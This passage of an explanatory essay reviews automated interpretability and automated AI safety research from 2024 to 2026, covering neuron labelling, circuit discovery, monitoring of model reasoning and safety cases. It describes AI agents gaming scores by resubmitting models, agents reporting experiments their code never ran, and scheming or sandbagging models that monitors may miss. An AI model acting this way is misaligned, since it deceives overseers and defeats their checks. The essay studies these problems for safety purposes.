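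These worst-case results imply that any fast method will fail on some networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the problems easier, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate the single-input circuit questions into satisfiability problems and use existing solvers.

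Existing methods also solve an easier problem. The algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) removes one component at a time as long as the model's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is well suited to finding the circuits in the table's second row, which are easy to find. The whole network gives the right output, so if an empty one does not, removing neurons one by one must eventually change the output. The circuit just before that change qualifies, though it may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Marks and colleagues similarly keep whatever exceeds a threshold and do not look for the smallest possible circuit.

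One reader of Cirstea's link post doubted that the paper's problems were worth caring about. This seems right for the problem of finding the smallest circuit, since a safety researcher can tolerate some unnecessary neurons. But the objection is much weaker for the question of whether a circuit matches the model on every possible input. A developer wants to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, and a circuit that matches the model on a thousand test sentences can still differ from it on the next one.

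Later work supports this. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one widely used method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a single task, copying a sequence, and varied only how common the words were. The methods again found circuits with different structures, but the circuits carried out the same computation.

The word "approximate" in Cirstea's suggestion is therefore important. If one model can yield several circuits for the same task, circuits from two models will rarely match connection by connection, even when the models work in the same way. Researchers would have to compare what the circuits compute, which is harder to automate than comparing lists of connections.

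The search for circuits has become more automatic. *MechRL* (2026) trained an agent to find circuits for twelve behaviours, and the agent then found circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search for each. Cirstea's suggestion, however, requires transfer between models rather than between behaviours. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen discovery algorithms in one library, so researchers can run the same checks on all their results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for provable guarantees, which most methods lack.

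### What the labels would be for

Cirstea proposed several safety uses for this work in October and November 2024. One was to intervene on a model's internals. Transluce's interface already let users do a version of this by describing a concept, finding the neurons whose descriptions matched it, and strengthening or suppressing them.

An accurate label does not show how a neuron affects the network's behavior, as with OpenAI's full-stop neuron. If a neuron that activates on insults helps the model stay polite, switching it off would make the model ruder. Anyone who intervenes on a neuron needs to measure its effect and know what else it does. Choi and colleagues found that descriptions help more with steering a model when they rule out related contexts where the neuron is irrelevant. The repaired classifier shows that such interventions can work, but in that case the researchers chose features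 by their measured effects and could check the outcome on balanced data.

Cirstea's second proposed use was monitoring. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. People can check this reasoning for signs of a bad plan, as long as it reflects how the model reaches its answer. In a LessWrong discussion that November, another researcher predicted that companies would move from readable reasoning to private jargon, and then to models that reason largely without words, because each step would make models more capable. Cirstea asked whether cheap automated interpretability might provide another "defensive line" once written reasoning was no longer reliable. Cirstea later added to the comment that, depending on research progress and cost, fully automated monitoring might also use sparse feature circuits for dangerous capabilities. The other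 researcher agreed that interpretability was a further line of defence and said it would "hopefully be ready in time".

A monitor would need to have very few false alarms. Suppose it watches 1,000 neurons with worrying labels, and each activates for some innocent reason on one token in 10,000. A 1,000-token answer would then set off about 100 false alarms. The monitor would also have to detect plans that no single neuron represents, and keep working if training rewarded activity that it misses. Models that reason without words pose a further problem for Transluce's method, which infers a neuron's meaning from the text on which it activates. If much of the computation happens between words, the text may reveal little about that computation.

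The third use was a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In a comment on 26 October, Cirstea distinguished a core system, such as a language model, from an amplified system that adds tools or more computation. Developers could keep the core model weak enough to trust and add capability through the amplification, as Cirstea thought MAIA's design had begun to do. As they became more confident in the amplified system, they could let it do more of the safety research on the core system, including research on its deeper internals.

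Transluce's result fits this plan well. Cirstea pointed out that the explainers were below ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic requires stronger protections against catastrophic misuse, and were "very unlikely to be scheming because bad at prerequisites". Scheming requires skills such as working out when one is being tested, and GPT-4o-mini was not good at them. Choosing the best of 25 guesses is also a simple form of amplification, but its returns level off, so more guesses alone will not make a weak explainer arbitrarily good.

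A safety case would need evidence that a weak explainer can understand a much stronger model, which could use concepts the explainer lacks. Transluce showed only that a model can label neurons in a model of its own size. The case would also need some limit on what the unexplained parts of the network could do, because even if an honest explainer labels 95% of a model correctly, the other 5% could contain a dangerous mechanism.

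### The argument, reconstructed

Cirstea never set out these points as one argument. Put together from the comments, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated interpretability "can be applied cheaply". (Cirstea's words.)
2. It "seems to now be roughly human-level on some metrics". (Cirstea's words.)
3. Agents can test their explanations by experiment. (A reconstruction, based on Cirstea's use of MAIA.)
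4. The models that do the work are "very unlikely to be scheming". (Cirstea's words, about Transluce's explainers.)
5. Developers can therefore hand more and more interpretability research to weak, trusted models, and use the results to make stronger models safer. (A reconstruction of the safety-case proposal.)

Transluce's work supports the claims about cost, human-level scores and weak models, while MAIA supports the one about experiments. Neither system did all of this, since Transluce's explainer ran no experiments on the network and MAIA relied on GPT-4V, one of the strongest models of its time. Choi and colleagues avoided long exchanges with an explainer because of the expense, so an agent that experiments on every neuron might not be cheap.

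Cirstea's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that explaining the parts of a network will tell developers enough about what the whole network will do. Marks and colleagues limited their circuit for subject-verb agreement across a phrase like "that the managers like" to 86 parts so that people could annotate them all. The circuit reproduced 21% of the performance of the full model, which had 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model Transluce labelled.

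## How the case stands after the results of 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 comments, Cirstea leaves open whether interpretability is easier to automate than other safety research. The 2025 post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that it is, because a computer could check whether an interpretability method works. By contrast, nobody has a formula for measuring progress on questions such as whether a model seeks power.

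### A reward for methods that help

The post proposes training an AI researcher to invent interpretability methods. Each new method first processes the target model without knowing what anyone will ask about it, and stores what it finds. A second agent then works on tasks the AI researcher has never seen, once with these findings and once without. The reward for each task depends on two differences:

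performance gain = performance with findings − performance without

computation saved = computation without findings − computation with

The tasks are questions about the model's behaviour that are slow to answer by brute force but have answers that are easy to mark. One is how well the model could do on a test with the best possible prompt. Another is whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, will also work on other requests. Trying thousands of prompts would answer either question, so a method that answers it faster has probably found something real inside the network. About 25 tasks would be enough, according to the post. AI judges cannot supply the reward, because the AI researcher would learn to exploit their biases.

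This is a much better target than the explanation score, because a vague label such as "related to food" would get no credit unless it helped someone predict what the model does.

The post forecasts that AI will be able to automate open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, between 2027 and 2030 (a 66% interval). It assumes this requires AI that can do tasks that take humans 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. Starting from one-hour tasks, 40 hours is 5.3 doublings away and 1,000 hours is about ten, so the wait could be from a year and a half to nearly seven years.

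Even if the training works, the methods might not explain much:

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts people understand | 5% |
| Circuits, features or similar structures that account for much of its performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that gives people little systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that ignore the network's internals do better | 15% |
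| Something else | 20% |

The post also argues that methods of the second kind probably would not detect scheming towards a long-term goal. Such a goal might play out over inputs ten times longer than any used to develop the method, so its training would not have rewarded representing that goal. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is more likely to be detected because the training tasks already reward finding out what the model can do. The difficulty of detecting long-term scheming is a serious limitation for Cirstea's plan, in which weak, trusted models help to show that a stronger one is safe, because such scheming is one of the main things they would need to rule out.

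### Safety or capabilities first

An opposing forecast is that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before most areas of safety research. It is based on scores for ten research areas, each a weighted average of ratings from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as short tasks and clear feedback. Capabilities areas average 6.5 and safety areas 5.2. Interpretability scores 5.5, behind two other safety areas: tests for dangerous capabilities, and control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also considers insight-heavy interpretability harder to automate than evaluations or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

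The ratings are rough judgements, partly supplied by chatbots, but they help show where the two forecasts disagree. Interpretability scores 3.9 for feedback, compared with 7.5 for research on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. If a reward like the one in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* raised interpretability's feedback score to 7.5, its total would rise to about 6.6, just above the capabilities average. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can build such a reward.

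Cirstea expects safety research to do well. In a comment beginning "Strong disagree", listed on Cirstea's LessWrong profile in November 2026, Cirstea argues that published results are already stronger for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research. One example is *Claudini*, in which automated research discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models. The other is Anthropic's automated work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed answers and should end up better than the weaker model. Cirstea's explanation is that many areas of safety research need much less computing power, so agents can make many more attempts on the same budget.

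The point about computing power is convincing, and even the opposing forecast supports it, rating interpretability 7.9 on this factor and pre-training research 2.1. The comparison of published results is weaker evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities results secret. Safety could lead in published results but trail once unpublished ones are counted. Extra attempts are also useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded.

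### Agents as interpretability researchers

By 2026, agents were doing more in interpretability than labelling neurons. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher told Claude to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark and left it running overnight. The autoencoders' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, which the researcher had not thought possible. Claude had adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper it found on its own.

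This is research on methods, which neither FIND nor MAIA attempted. However, the benchmark can give an exact score only because its creators know the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and an autoencoder that does better on artificial data may do no better on a real model.

Other agents work on real language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that searches for features in Google's Gemma 2 models, proposes explanations, tests them on seven measures and revises them. Its explanations were better than those written in one attempt, and it records every hypothesis and experiment for people to check. This partly fills a gap in the evidence from 2024, when Transluce's explainer ran no experiments on the network and MAIA studied image networks.

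The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) designs its own experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. Its analyses appear competitive with earlier ones by people. The paper nevertheless warns against judging agents by whether they reproduce published findings, partly because an agent may simply repeat an answer it read in its training data. It proposes a measure based on how similarly components function.

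Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, is optimistic about agents running the experiments. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the network. General-purpose coding agents could already search for circuits on request. Tan thinks the bottleneck has moved to reviewing and trusting the agents' work. For example, an agent might report an ablation study that its code never ran, or "validate" a circuit by checking that its components appear on a list.

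Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to catch such problems. It reads the code as well as the report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tried it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced ten replications and ten answers to open-ended questions. People had written the other ten projects. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

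MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures human reviewers found, plus 51 they had missed. It agreed with them more than 80% of the time, but this fell to about 45% on average when it could not see or run the code. The human reviewers took 2.2 hours per project, so an automated reviewer could save a lot of expert time.

These are promising results for routine checking. But MechEvalAgent still missed 23% of the failures people found, and those people were three of the paper's own authors, with only one reviewing each project. It also has the most trouble where the standard is unclear. Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise, and says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

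### Anthropic's ten alignment failures

The largest of these demonstrations of automated safety research concerns training rather than interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

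Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and shared results on a forum. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. An evaluator then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved on each of three to five safety benchmarks:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

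The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops sharply if the fraction for any one benchmark is low. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

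Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $128, excluding graphics processors, and one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

This comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, but the researchers could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. The hidden benchmark is more reliable evidence because the agents could not choose methods by their scores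 on it.

The methods may also have done some harm. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the problems. None of these drops disqualified a method, because the check could miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

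In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for Cirstea's idea that weaker models can help align stronger ones, but the experiment covered only failures people already knew how to measure.

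The study supports Cirstea's general case for automated safety research but provides little evidence about interpretability. The agents changed how models behaved, and benchmarks measured their success. Nobody had to explain what had changed inside the models. Another version of the paper has a more cautious and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

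### What the agents should label

Cheap labels are useful only if agents label the right things. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on the features of sparse autoencoders. After these disappointing results, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

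In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued for returning to neurons. Cammarata had started OpenAI's neuron-explanation project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers had adopted autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread such cases, and that a neuron usually starts by detecting one concept and expands to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

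Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In its 2023 project, OpenAI counted under 2% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and what qualifies as one job, so it is only a rough guide.

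Anthropic's fellows programme reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples shows a weakness in Transluce's labels. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". This looks fixable, because agents could also label what neurons contribute to the model's output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) already use agents to write descriptions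 and test how well these predict a neuron's behaviour.

If these findings hold up, they strengthen Cirstea's case considerably. Agents could study a network directly, without first training an autoencoder that might distort it. But labelling neurons is still far from understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

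Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, since knowing what each neuron does does not explain how thousands of neurons work together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. An agent explaining a larger model's answer would therefore have many more interactions to work out, even with a perfect label on every neuron.

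Neuron labels can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Neurons could be most valuable where there are no labelled examples for training a classifier.

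Demand for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Cirstea had asked about this situation in 2024, when he suggested automated interpretability as another line of defence. The new priorities support that use more than they support cataloguing every part of a network.

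### Errors that pass review

Even if agents become good at all of this and produce thousands of interpretability results about a new model, developers will still have to combine these results into a judgement about whether the model is safe. The errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which reviewers miss or which many results share, could make this judgement badly wrong.

They consider a chain of models in which each generation helps assess the next, so a misaligned model deployed by mistake would help assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

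If Cammarata is right, interpretability has a good example of a shared error. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became standard evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but Cammarata now writes that no later part of the network used the supposed feature. The correction took about seven years, which is longer than a safety assessment could wait.

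Anthropic's study gives some evidence that agents propose similar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, following an earlier paper, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. Running more copies did not produce a wide range of independent ideas, though human researchers follow the literature too, and the agents switched techniques on two problems when another worked better.

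Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easy to judge and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they need some way to check that it has. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods for combining the answers do not handle the correlations between them.

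Cirstea is more hopeful. Another comment on the November 2026 profile addresses worries of this kind, though it does not mention Bowkis and colleagues. In it, Cirstea argues that people can "bootstrap" from the work of today's safe systems to work that is harder to evaluate, and suggests doing so through weak-to-strong research, automated reviewing, and automating parts of whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer), such as tracing cells in images.

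Automated reviewing has the best evidence of these so far, but MechEvalAgent is most useful for questions that running the code can answer. It agreed with people much less when it had only documents to read, which is a bad sign for questions that code can't answer, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. Weak-to-strong research has a related difficulty, because researchers can measure whether the student outperforms its teacher only on problems where they know the answers.

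Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help settle this. One is to give non-experts AI assistance on problems that only experts can judge unaided, and see whether the non-experts reach the experts' verdicts. Another is to use research questions that scientists answered only after a model's training cutoff, so that the model cannot have memorised the result.
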